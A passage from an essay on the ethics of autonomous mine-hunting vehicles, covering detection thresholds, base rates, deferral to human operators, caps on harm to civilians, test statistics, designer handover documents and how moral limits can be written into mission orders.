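In the first sea, switching from B to A prevents 3 misses and adds about 78 false alarms, so A is better only if a miss is at least about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. In the second sea, the same switch prevents 0.3 misses and adds about 80 false alarms, so a miss would have to be at least about 266 times as bad.

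The general formula is that A is better when

M/F > (extra false-alarm rate ÷ extra detection rate) × (harmless contacts ÷ mines).

The first factor comes from the curve and is the same in both seas (0.08/0.15). The second depends on the base rate, the share of contacts that are mines, and rises from 49 in the first sea to 499 in the second. A navy that chose A for the first sea and kept it for the second would accept about ten times as many false alarms for each extra mine found. The same setting would then imply a very different trade-off between finding mines and harming other people.

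With M = 100 and F = 20, B is the better setting in the first sea. Its expected harm is about 790, against 2,060 for A. Switching the charges off and leaving all 1,000 contacts alone would give 2,000, slightly better than A. Although A finds 95% of the mines, 98 of its 117 detonations hit something harmless.

Software that calculated each probability correctly would already account for the base rate, but developers often train and test on sets with a far higher share of mines than the sea contains. Suppose half of the training images showed mines and the software gives a new contact a 90% probability of being one. Such an image is then nine times as common among mines as among harmless objects. In the first sea, where the odds of a mine are 20 to 980, the contact's odds are 180 to 980, or a probability of about 16%. In the second sea, the probability is under 2%. With a threshold of 17%,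 the vehicle should leave this contact alone in both seas, but the uncorrected software would have it set off a charge.

The correction assumes that mines and harmless objects look the same on sonar as they did in training. On a new seabed or against a new type of mine, the estimates can be wrong even after they are corrected for the base rate. Testers can check for this by collecting the contacts that the software gave about a 20% chance of being mines and counting how many were. If only one in twenty was a mine, the probabilities are badly calibrated and the threshold formula is unreliable. It is then safer to choose between settings by their measured error rates, as in the table, provided the tests took place in similar water.

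### Leaving a contact for a person

The vehicle can also defer to a person. Let D be the loss from doing so, including the delay, the person's time, any danger in going back, and the person's mistakes. Those mistakes can be common. DOT&E reported that, in tests of the Navy's remote mine-hunting system, fleet operators frequently misclassified moored mines, which float on a cable, as objects on the seabed.

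Deferring is better than leaving the object alone when D is less than pM, which means p is above D/M. It is better than setting off a charge when D is less than (1 − p)F, which means p is below 1 − D/F. The vehicle should therefore defer when p is between D/M and 1 − D/F.

With M = 100 and F = 20 as before, D = 1 if a working link lets an operator look at a clear image immediately. The vehicle then defers everything between 1% and 95%. If contact is lost and somebody has to make a second trip, D might rise to 12, which would shrink the band to between 12% and 40%.

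| Probability of a mine | With a link (D = 1) | Without a link (D = 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 5% | Defer | Leave alone |
| 30% | Defer | Defer |
| 60% | Defer | Set off a charge |
| 97% | Set off a charge | Set off a charge |

The contact with a 60% chance of being a mine is the troubling one. With a link, a person would have looked at it. Without one, the vehicle blows it up, although four in ten such objects are harmless. The vehicle also now dismisses as harmless a contact with a one-in-twenty chance of being a mine. Losing the link therefore makes it more likely both to destroy harmless objects and to miss mines, even though nobody has changed their view of how bad either error is. If D reaches about 16.7, the band closes and a person never judges any contact.

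D depends on choices that people make, so a large D is not necessarily a reason to let isolated machines decide more for themselves. If ships can take another route for a day, or if the navy keeps a second vehicle with a camera ready, D stays low even when no message gets through. D can also rise because a vehicle comes back with 300 deferred contacts and only two analysts to review them. A commander who sees a large D in the plan should ask what it would take to reduce it before accepting a narrow band.

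### Weighing costs or capping the danger

Planners who do not want to put a number on F can instead set a limit on the chance of harming a civilian, then choose the setting that misses the fewest mines within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach when the limit applies to the false-alarm rate.

For the mine hunt, a limit on civilian harm has to count every detonation, not just the false alarms. Suppose each detonation has a 1 in 500 chance of injuring someone, even after the vehicle waits for boats to leave. Setting A produces 117 detonations in the first sea and B about 36. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.998ⁿ for n detonations, or about 21% for A and 7% for B. Limiting that chance to 10% per mission rules out A, however bad a missed mine would be.

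A risk of 1 in 500 looks negligible for a single contact, so planners can miss how such risks add up. Four missions with setting B each stay under the limit, but together they have a 25% chance of injuring somebody. The order therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to a detonation, a mission or the whole campaign. If it covers the campaign, someone has to track the total risk across vehicles that can't communicate, for instance by assigning each vehicle a share of the limit before launch.

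The limit also has to appear in the requirements. In 2006, DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)* criticised the Navy's requirements document for setting no maximum for false classifications per square mile, and recommended adding one. Without it, the system could meet its requirements while marking so many harmless objects as possible mines that a commander might avoid an area unnecessarily. By fiscal 2014 the Navy had limits on false classifications, which the sonar exceeded, but the requirement for search speed still did not account for false alarms. In both reports, DOT&E was concerned about lost time and needlessly avoided water, not injured civilians. But the omission would have the same effect on a vehicle carrying explosive charges, because a contractor has little reason to reduce an error that the contract doesn't limit.

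Capping has two advantages over weighing. It gives each fisherman some protection that a large enough benefit to shipping can't override, and people can check whether the cap has been met without agreeing on what a life is worth. But a 10% cap allows a risk of 9.9% and forbids one of 10.1%, though the two are almost the same, and it counts a risk of 3% as no better than one of 9.9%.

A mission can also stay within the cap while causing more harm than it prevents. In the sea with 2 mines, setting B leads to about 22 detonations and a 4% chance of injury, well within the limit. On average, 20 of those detonations are false alarms and the rest remove 1.6 mines. At M = 100 and F = 20, this prevents 160 units of harm and causes 400. Planners who weighed the two harms would reject setting B there and look for a stricter one.

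The two methods work better together. The commander sets a limit on harm to civilians that no benefit can justify exceeding, and weighs that harm against missed hazards below the limit. The legal duty of proportionality is a separate test, and a mission that stays within the limit can still fail it.

### Putting lives on one scale

Choosing a setting implies a ratio between M and F, even if nobody states it. Anyone who chooses A over B in the first sea accepts 26 extra false alarms for each extra mine found. If they wouldn't accept that when asked directly, they have chosen the wrong setting. This is part of the reply to the many people who find it repugnant to measure a sailor's death in lost containers, as M and F may seem to do.

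This reply has limits. A commander who has never seen the error rates hasn't judged that a miss is 26 times as bad, and it would be unfair to attribute that judgment to her afterwards. Choosing A also commits her only to a ratio of 26 or more. So she only needs to know whether she would put the ratio above or below the point where the better setting changes, and most people can probably answer that more honestly than they could name a figure for M.

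A single F of 20 gives all 98 false alarms the same weight, though perhaps 97 waste a charge and one breaks a gas pipeline. Setting F separately for different kinds of objects is more useful than arguing over one average. For example, a planner can give the vehicle a map of pipelines with a much higher F around them, which raises the threshold there.

The scale also doesn't show who is at risk. If the navy is opening the channel for cargo ships, both errors mostly endanger civilians, with one putting the ships' crews at risk and the other putting fishermen at risk. The two groups may come from different countries, and the fishermen may gain nothing from the cargo. If the navy is opening the channel for its own warships, M is mainly danger to sailors and H is danger to civilians. The threshold then sets how much danger to civilians the navy accepts to protect its own people.

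### Danger to troops or danger to civilians

In the rooftop case from Afghanistan that van Diggelen and colleagues retell, an air strike would endanger any families inside the building, while approaching it would endanger the soldiers.

The political theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must take care to reduce harm to civilians, not merely avoid intending it, and must accept some extra danger to themselves in doing so. He reasons that soldiers create the danger by fighting where civilians live, while the civilians have done nothing to make themselves targets. Walzer doesn't ask soldiers to accept unlimited danger, but his view provides no formula for how much they should accept.

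A state has duties to its soldiers as well as to civilians. It may have conscripted them, it sends them into danger, and they can't refuse. An army that loses too many soldiers while protecting civilians may also fail to stop an enemy who would harm more civilians. These are good reasons to count soldiers' lives fully, but they don't show that a state may count civilians' lives for less.

In the mine hunt, the dispute affects D, the penalty for deferring. Suppose that 10 of its 12 units represent danger to the divers who would make the second trip, and 2 represent delay. Counting the divers' danger in full gives a deferral band of 12% to 40%, so the vehicle blows up the 60% contact without a diver inspecting it. A commander who thinks that divers should accept more danger for the fishermen's sake might count the divers' danger at half. D then falls to 7, the band widens to between 7% and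 65%, and a diver inspects that contact. Choosing a weighting is a moral judgment, and a planner who enters "12" without explaining it has taken a side in the dispute.

### Value judgements in the software

Inductive risk is the philosophical problem of choosing how much evidence is enough when a mistake would hurt someone. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this problem makes ethics part of science. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

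Heather Douglas developed the argument further. *Inductive Risk* quotes her view that scientists should weigh the possible social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she points out that philosophers noticed in the 1950s and 1960s that values can't be kept entirely out of how scientists justify their claims.

A well-known objection is that scientists don't have to accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do about it. Sonar software with a working link could do this by reporting "16%" to an officer, who would then decide. But a vehicle out of contact has to act on the 16% without anyone to make that decision, so someone must have chosen the threshold beforehand. If the commander didn't, the developer's default applies.

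*The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Developers are in a similar position when they brief a commander, since they choose which error rates to present and how confident to sound.

Developers also make value judgements before anyone sets a threshold. The Prindle Institute (2021) summarises the philosopher Karaca's argument that developers who train a classifier must choose whether to give all errors the same weight. Equal weights amount to a judgement that missing a mine is no worse than blowing up a container. Karaca adds that the people who later accept and use the model also face inductive risk.

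Developers can easily overlook this when they use the F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's quality. The score equals 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), so it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. In the first sea, setting A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.58. A developer who picks the higher score will choose B, even for a navy that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm and should therefore use A.

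### Published error rates

*Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of this kind for a mine classifier trained on 1,170 sonar images and for a much larger general-purpose image model. The classifier found about 91% of mine-like contacts, and the larger model found 88%. The test used 86 image patches. If about half of them showed mine-like contacts, as the size of the dataset suggests, the gap is roughly one contact. A test set that is half mines is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a commander should expect in a sea where one contact in fifty is a mine.

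Results on land are weaker. *HoloMine* (2025) presents a synthetic dataset for recognising buried landmines, on which some models reached an F1 score of 69%. The paper calls this unsatisfactory for landmine detection.

Tests of equipment in service are closer to what a commander needs, but the public results have large gaps. In 2019, the US Navy tested Knifefish, an underwater mine-hunting vehicle, near the entrance to Boston harbour. DOT&E noted that the waters resembled those in which the developers had tuned the software, and that the test included only a few types of mine, which the developers had also used. The test produced no data on whether the system could distinguish mines from mine-like objects and clutter, so nobody can draw the false-alarm side of the curve from it. The complete analysis is classified, so the Navy may know more than the public.

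Newer evidence is no more reassuring. In its fiscal 2025 report, *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, DOT&E couldn't determine whether the Navy's current mine-countermeasures package is effective, because the Navy had supplied too little data on two of the package's airborne systems. In Military Times' *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026), the analyst Ethan Connell says that in tests in clear water off southern California, the systems reported both more and fewer mines than were there. This is one analyst's account and gives no error rates, but if it's right, a different threshold alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

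### Who supplies which number

No single person in the mine hunt knows enough to set the threshold well, because the developer can't know how many mines the enemy laid and the commander can't measure the detector's performance curve at sea.

| Quantity | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- |
| The curve of achievable error pairs, for each kind of seabed | Developers and testers |
| The base rate, with a range | Intelligence staff |
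| The cost of deferring | The planner |
| The costs of the two errors, any cap on civilian harm, and so the point on the curve | The commander |

The commander should get advice on the harm to fishermen from people who represent them, but the choice of threshold is hers. If the developers ship the vehicle with a fixed threshold, they make that choice instead of her.

The base rate is probably the least reliable of these numbers, as the uncertainty about the Strait of Hormuz suggests, but a commander can still work with a range. Suppose her intelligence staff think that between 2 and 20 of every 1,000 contacts are mines. If she considers a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm, setting B is better across the whole range, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change her decision. If she considers a miss 100 times as bad, A is better at 20 mines and B is better at 2. The two settings are then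 equally good at about 5 mines per 1,000 contacts, so she should ask her staff whether the true figure is higher or lower than that. If they can't tell, she should first send the vehicle out without charges.

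## What designers settle and must tell operators

The commander of the mine hunt can choose a decision threshold only if the designers gave her a control for it, and to choose well she needs them to tell her the vehicle's error rates. Before she first sees the vehicle, they have also decided what it can sense and which objects it can recognise.

### Choices fixed before the commander sees the vehicle

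Each of the invented design choices below affects somebody outside the design team.

| Choice | Example in the mine hunt | Consequence for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | The vehicle listens for engines but has no other way to detect boats | Crews who drift with their engines off lose the protection of the distance rule |
| Training examples | Many sonar images of sand and few of mud | Ships in muddy channels face more missed mines |
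| Categories | "Mine" and "not a mine" | The vehicle can't label an object "unsure" and leave it for a person |
| Default settings | A threshold of 50% | Unless someone changes it, a missed mine counts as no worse than a false alarm |
| Adjustable range | Thresholds from 30% to 70% | A commander who judges that 17% is right can't select it |
| Warnings | An alert for a low battery, but none for an untested seabed | The planner learns of danger to the vehicle but not of danger to ships |

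These choices put some people at more risk than others, and a commander can't add a sensor a week before launch. This is true even if engineers made all the choices for ordinary reasons, such as cost, weight and battery life.

Operators need to know about some of the choices developers make to improve the software. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), calls for training data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For balance, developers may need to make a rare class, such as mines, more common in the training data than in the real world. This helps the software learn what a mine looks like, but developers then have to correct its probabilities for the real base rate or tell the navy what share of the training images showed mines.

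Designers also decide which rules a commander can change. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019) advised the Dutch defence ministry to build core rules on the use of force into its systems and let commanders add rules for each mission. A built-in ban on detonations within 300 metres of a vessel would protect fishermen if a commander acted hastily, but it would also stop her from destroying a mine when a disabled ferry 250 metres away is drifting towards it. Designers may still be right to make the rule unchangeable, but they should tell her that they did and why.

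Operators can stop checking a setting even when they are able to adjust it. *Remote Monitoring of Military Divers*, a British training case, describes a system that warns when a diver's ability to make decisions deteriorates. Before an operation, the diver agrees whether a person, the software or both will monitor them, and whether the monitor may override them if they are incapacitated. The project team worried that people would assume consent once they used the equipment routinely. They proposed a physical check at start-up for each new user or session, with random sampling of the confirmations. The mine-hunting vehicle could similarly be designed not to start until the commander confirms the threshold, so that a setting chosen for one sea doesn't carry over unnoticed to another.

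### Approved operating conditions

Designers and armed forces can also restrict where and when a system is used. The approved conditions are those in which people have judged that the system, as designed, will behave in a morally acceptable way. Van Diggelen and colleagues call these conditions the system's "moral operational design domain".

One example is Goalkeeper, a gun made by Thales that defends ships against missiles and can fire autonomously. Crews use its automatic mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. These limits replace hard judgements with easier ones. Few civilian objects approach a ship at the speed of a missile, so the software doesn't have to infer intentions. The crew can also check their surroundings before switching the mode on, and switch it off as the ship nears a harbour.

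Nobody can do that for a vehicle that has been out of contact for nine hours. Its approved conditions should therefore be ones that will hold for the whole mission, such as the type of seabed, or that its sensors can check. "No fishing boats nearby" is unsuitable for a vehicle that can't detect a boat with its engine off.

The Ministry of Defence uses a related but more technical idea, the operational design domain, which is the environment in which a system has shown acceptable performance. The ministry warns in its directive that AI can't be expected to be reliable outside this domain and may still make errors inside it. A crowded harbour might fall within the domain because a vehicle could detect mines well there, but using explosives could still be unacceptable because of the people nearby.

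Some systems are not acceptable under any conditions, which amounts to a ban on them. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a machine that can do great harm and behaves too unpredictably for people to keep it under meaningful control. They prefer restrictions to a general ban where restrictions work, because a general ban could expose soldiers to fire that a robot might have taken instead. For example, armed land robots could be allowed on open battlefields but not in cities.

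The British ministry accepts that a concept could be inherently impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that its processes would make the concept acceptable. That may be true of most military software, which includes logistics and personnel tools. It's a risky assumption for an armed machine that nobody can recall, because a team that expects to find acceptable conditions may keep adjusting the limits until it finds some. It would be safer to start with no approved conditions and add each one only when evidence supports it. This would be separate from the legal review of a new weapon.

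### What tests can establish

Suppose that testers run n independent trials in which the vehicle fails each time with probability p. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on p, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 are needed to support the claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, at most about 5% of 300-trial series would have no failures. It is not the probability that this vehicle's rate is below 1%.

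A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the 1% requirement but has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Testers should therefore decide the number of trials beforehand and report every trial. If they keep starting again until they get 300 trials without a failure, the 3/n bound no longer holds.

If each trial is a ten-hour mission, 300 trials would take one vehicle 125 days of continuous running, and 30,000 would take 34 years. The example mission's injury risk of 1 in 500 detonations is also hard to support by testing, because that would take about 1,500 detonations among boats without an injury, and no responsible navy would run that test with people aboard. Commercial pressure makes long tests even harder. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, since April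 2026 the British ministry has routed software and AI through a three-month procurement process, compared with an earlier average of six and a half years. Suppliers may bring test results, but three months leaves the ministry little time to check them at sea.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers might make 300 passes by driving the vehicle past each of 30 dummy mines ten times. But if the software misreads the shape of one mine, it may do so on all ten passes. In the worst case, the 300 passes count as only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.

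The trial conditions have to match those of the mission too. If 270 clean trials took place over sand and 30 over mud, the overall bound of 1% applies only to a seabed with the same mix. The bound for mud alone is about 10%. An enemy can lay a type of mine the testers have never seen, and no number of trials with older types gives a bound for the new one.

### Simulation and backup systems

Simulation is one way to run more trials. Siil (2021), in *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, built a simulator for testing how such vehicles cope with faults and cyberattacks. The dissertation's example is a tourism mission, but its method would also suit a mine hunt. Designers list the mission's objectives, then the capabilities and parts that each objective depends on. They work out how the failure of each part would affect the mission, reduce the most serious risks, and repeat the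 analysis, as Siil did over four rounds for the example vehicle.

One objective in the mine hunt is to avoid injuring boat crews, which depends on detecting boats with an underwater microphone. If mud clogs the microphone, it picks up no sound and the vehicle operates as if no boats are nearby. Designers could prevent this by making the vehicle check that the microphone picks up the vehicle's own motor before it sets off a charge. A tester who measured only how well the software recognised engine noise might never find the problem.

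Simulation is better at finding ways a vehicle can fail than at proving that failures are rare. A computer can simulate 30,000 missions far sooner than a vehicle can complete them, but the 3/n bound then applies only to the failure rate in simulation, not at sea. The Ministry of Defence advises care in validating synthetic data because software can pick up on different features than people do.

In a regulatory notice, the UK Military Aviation Authority (2025) accepted that AI may create safety risks that are difficult to quantify, and said it could not yet prescribe a way to resolve this without "architectural mitigation", meaning safeguards in the design of the wider system. Siil's design has a resilience module that checks the planned tour, monitors it, issues warnings and can permanently override the vehicle's normal control.

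A backup can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the mine-hunting vehicle needs two checks for nearby boats before it detonates, and each check misses fewer than 1 boat in 100. If the checks fail independently, both miss the same boat less than once in 10,000. Testers could support that figure with roughly 300 trials of each check without a miss, instead of 30,000 trials of the whole system. But if both checks rely on the same microphone, their failures aren't independent and the calculation is wrong.

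### How a screen can weaken accountability

An operator can know the error rates and still feel that the computer made the decision. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that distances people psychologically from the harm they cause. In one example, a cheerful cartoon dog in a military planning tool helped people plan attacks.

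Poor displays can also hide facts that the operator needs. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The controllers thought the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Cummings points out that the display didn't show the rate of change in altitude, so the crew had to work it out in combat from readings taken at different times. During the war in Iraq, Patriot missile crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

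Cummings cites an experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed at least some incorrect computer advice, although they could have checked it against other information. In a later flight-simulation experiment, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer such errors and performed better overall. These studies support the concern about automation bias, but they don't show that an interface acts as a moral buffer that makes people more willing to kill. That hypothesis is plausible, but Cummings didn't test it directly and relies on arguments about distance and examples from medicine and war.

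In the mine hunt, the most important screen is the one the planner uses before launch. A slider marked "sensitivity: low, medium, high" makes "high" sound like the careful choice. The designers could instead show that, among 1,000 contacts, the system at this setting is likely to find 19 mines, miss 1 and flag 98 harmless objects. They could also require the planner to write down why she accepts those numbers.

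Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task they share. That conflicts with the advice to spread prior control among people with different knowledge. A practical compromise would be to let many people supply information but have one named person choose each setting.

### The commander in the Chinese Room

*Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (Hew, 2017) makes a stronger claim about interfaces, using a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room. Cards with Chinese symbols come in through a slot, and he follows an English rulebook to choose which cards to send out. People outside receive sensible answers, but the man doesn't understand the conversation. Searle used this to argue that a computer running a program doesn't have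 a mind merely because it gives the right answers.

Hew replaces the man in the room with a commander who sees symbols on a screen and responds according to rules. If she handles the symbols without considering what they stand for, she contributes as little understanding as the man did. Hew concludes that a system that makes her work this way undermines her moral agency, her capacity to deserve praise or blame for her actions. He proposes that preserving it requires her to work with the meaning of the information and to be able to check that the symbols are true, including that the sensors work and suit the conditions.

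Hew tests the idea on the Vincennes. The airliner had been given track number 4474, but the crew later merged its track with another ship's, and it became 4131. The system then reassigned 4474 to a different aircraft. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, at least one crew member appears to have typed in the number and found an aircraft that was descending. The captain probably meant the aircraft coming towards them, but the crew member looked up the aircraft that now had that number. Hew had first suspected that the ship's design made the commander and his team process information without understanding it. He couldn't establish what they were thinking, so he settled on the narrower explanation that meaning was lost as people and machines passed information along.

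This is good evidence that an interface can separate a symbol from its meaning, but weaker evidence that a person then loses moral agency. The man in Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese, but he still has a mind and knows that he is following instructions he can't interpret. If he knew that some of the cards launched missiles, we would expect him to stop and ask. A commander in that position may have an excuse for a particular error but not for continuing. Hew allows for part of this objection. Drawing on Aristotle, he holds that someone who could have checked the sensors and chose not to is responsible for her ignorance.

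His second condition is more useful for a machine out of contact. A planner can't check the sonar during the mission, but she can ask beforehand whether trials have cleared it for that seabed and depth. If the designers don't tell her, she can't know whether "80% mine" on her screen is reliable there.

### What UK guidance asks of suppliers

The Ministry of Defence describes the first part of JSP 936 as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The directive separates what people "must" do from what they "should" do. Teams that buy AI must require suppliers to show they are competent to deliver a product reliable enough for its intended use. Suppliers that build on other companies' software must explain why this doesn't undermine confidence in the result. The origin of training and test data, including third-party data, must be documented.

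Every model for real-world use must also come with the information people need to take its risks into account. Tests must cover the boundaries of the operating conditions and realistic unusual cases, and must show that the system behaves safely outside those conditions. The ministry only recommends that this information include the model's assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. It also only recommends that models provide measures of uncertainty users can understand, and that contracts consider access to the data and algorithms. For an isolated weapon, these recommendations seem just as important as the requirements, because a commander can't query the software during the mission, and the navy may need the data to find out why it failed.

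The ministry's *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, another training case, describes a commander who approves a strike on the advice of software that has flawed data about civilian movements. The developers should have made the software warn of the limits of its data and offer alternatives. The case divides responsibility among the developers, the armed force that trains the users, and the commander, who remains "ultimately accountable". It also recommends a human in the loop for decisions with high risk to civilians. Without a communications link, no human can be in the loop, so the commander needs the warnings before launch.

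This guidance shows what the ministry wants, which may differ from what its suppliers deliver. In its covering note, the ministry says the directive is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development in 2024. The second part of *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how demanding it is.

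### What an adequate handover contains

The designers of the mine-hunting vehicle should give the navy a document with at least the following information. The entries are invented.

- **Tested conditions:** sand and mud at depths of 10 to 40 metres, with three types of mine. Nobody has tested the vehicle near wrecks.
- **Error rates by condition:** over sand, the vehicle found 114 of 120 mines and wrongly flagged 200 of 2,000 harmless objects. Over mud, it found all 12 mines, which is consistent with a miss rate as high as 22%.
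- **Known failures:** it doesn't detect boats with their engines off.
- **Adjustable settings:** the commander can set the threshold between 10% and 90%, with the expected errors for each setting. She can't change the 300-metre minimum distance.
- **Changes since testing:** the supplier has updated the sonar software, and the navy has shortened crew training from three weeks to one.

Without the number of trials, the result for mud would look better than the one for sand. The last entry includes training because changes in training and procedures can alter how people use equipment, as the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7 Equipment design manufacture and maintenance* (2024) points out. After a software update, operators cannot assume the old error rates still apply until someone repeats enough of the tests.

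The document must also be clear to the people who rely on it. JSP 936 requires the senior officer responsible for AI in the receiving organisation to understand and accept the risk. But that officer may never plan a mine hunt, so the planner and the commander need their own explanation.

Suppose the commander signs a 400-page technical file that she has had neither the training nor the time to understand. Signing may make her formally accountable, but she still doesn't know enough to judge the designers' choices or compensate for them. If the vehicle misses a mine because of a weakness described on page 312, she didn't knowingly accept that weakness. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a similar problem, known as a moral crumple zone, with a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver. The driver takes the blame for a design fault without having had a real chance to prevent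 the crash.

The commander can't avoid responsibility by not reading the file. If a competent officer could have understood it in the time available, her ignorance is her own fault. If she knows she doesn't understand the vehicle but launches it anyway, she is responsible for taking that risk. The designers remain responsible for the weakness they failed to explain. Even after a clear handover, they are still responsible for poor work, but the commander is responsible for how she uses what they told her.

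The navy can check her understanding before she signs. An instructor could ask her how many harmless objects the vehicle is likely to blow up among 1,000 contacts, what it will do near a drifting boat, and which result she trusts least. If she can't answer, the designers should explain the vehicle again, and she shouldn't send it out with charges until she can answer.

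## Writing moral limits into mission orders

After the commander of the mine hunt chooses a threshold and decides how the vehicle should treat fishing boats, somebody has to put her decisions into orders that the vehicle can follow and she can check. Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, have developed a method based on how navies already command people. A captain's orders contain tasks and limits on how to carry them out, including rules of engagement, which state when a force may use its weapons. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) argue that robots should get orders in the same form. The moral limits are then constraints on ordinary tasks, and the robot doesn't need to make moral judgements of its own.

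### Three layers modelled on a submarine crew

The group's control software copies the chain of command on a crewed submarine. The bottom layer does the work of the sailors at the controls, such as moving the rudders and setting engine speed. The middle layer does the work of the watch officers, which includes searching areas, avoiding obstacles and keeping a model of the vehicle's surroundings. The top layer takes the captain's place and decides which task comes next.

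This top layer only starts a task, waits for the middle layer to report how the task ended, and looks up what the orders require next. It does no calculations about position or speed.

The group learned the value of this simplicity from its own vehicles. Phoenix, which it tested at sea in the mid-1990s, chose its steps by reasoning from rules and facts. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) reports that the software worked well, but that the researchers realised nobody can, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they used a fixed set of steps and branches, so they could check a mission by going through every possible outcome.

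### Orders with three exits

The group writes its orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured text format that people can read and computers can check for errors. The language has about a dozen goals, including search, patrol, rendezvous and attack. Each entry names a goal, the area and what to do next. In the group's standard example, an underwater vehicle searches area A, then takes an environmental sample there if the search succeeds or moves on to area B if it fails.

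An order can also specify how thorough a search must be. One of the group's sample orders requires an 80% probability of detection. In a mine hunt, that setting would be a moral choice as well as a technical one, because it would mean accepting that the vehicle may miss one mine in five.

The mission can be drawn as a graph in which an arrow leads from each possible outcome of a task to the next task. In 2013 each task had two outcomes, success and failure, and breaking an ethical constraint counted as a failure. The group later added a third outcome, called an exception, for when the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to.

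The mine hunt shows why a third exit is useful. The planner instructs the vehicle, once it has found a mine, to wait until no vessel is within one kilometre.

- **Success:** the water is clear, so the vehicle sets off the charge.
- **Failure:** an hour passes and boats are still nearby, so the vehicle records the mine's position and moves on.
- **Exception:** the microphone that listens for boats stops working, so the vehicle switches off its charges for the rest of the mission.

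If the order allowed only two outcomes, the vehicle would respond to a broken microphone as it would to a busy channel, by moving on to the next mine. Its charges would be live, and it would have no way to hear boats.

The vehicle has to keep checking its constraints during a task, but this helps only while it can still stop the task. If a charge has a two-minute fuse that nothing can cancel, a boat heading towards it at 10 knots gets about 600 metres closer before the explosion. A boat that was just over a kilometre away at the last check would be about 400 metres away when the charge explodes. The planner therefore has to allow for the fuse when she sets the minimum distance.

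### What the commander must be able to rely on

Brutzman and colleagues set three requirements for human control of a mission. The operator must understand how the mission flows from task to task. The operator and the vehicle must both be able to interpret the same description of the mission. That description must contain only tasks and constraints that people trust the vehicle to handle.

For the first requirement, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) suggests testing whether an officer can say that she understands and approves the mission, or that her own team could carry it out. If she can't, the orders are probably unclear. This is a good test of the orders, but an officer can understand every branch of the orders for a mine hunt without knowing how often the software mistakes a rock for a mine.

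The second requirement is that nothing changes the meaning of the orders between approval and execution. The 2020 report proposes digital signatures, which would reveal whether anyone had altered the file. But the group also promotes its language as convertible into the command languages of many robots. A conversion can introduce an error while the signature on the original remains valid, so somebody should test the converted orders too. A software update can also change what the orders mean without altering their text. If the new version no longer recognises small boats as vessels, an order to stay a kilometre from vessels no longer protects those boats.

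The third requirement depends on the test results that designers report at the handover. Even tasks that are trusted individually can fail when combined, for example when a long search leaves too little battery for the journey home.

### Rehearsing a rescue

The group has developed four standard missions: finding a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship from pirates, and responding to an enemy's deception involving a hospital ship. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) divides the first mission into five tasks and three end states. A drone or unmanned boat helps find the sailor while the ship follows its usual emergency procedure.

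The table uses their tasks and end states, but the exits are illustrative. The drone halts in all three end states, then prepares for recovery after success, deploys a beacon after failure, or awaits orders after an exception.

| Task | If it succeeds | If it fails | If a constraint is at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Launch | Task 2 | Failure state | Exception state |
| 2. Go to the sailor's best-known position | Task 4 | Task 3 | Exception state |
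| 3. Search for the sailor | Task 4 | Task 5 | Exception state |
| 4. Track the sailor until safe | Task 5 | Task 5 | Exception state |
| 5. Go to the recovery point | Success state | Failure state | Exception state |

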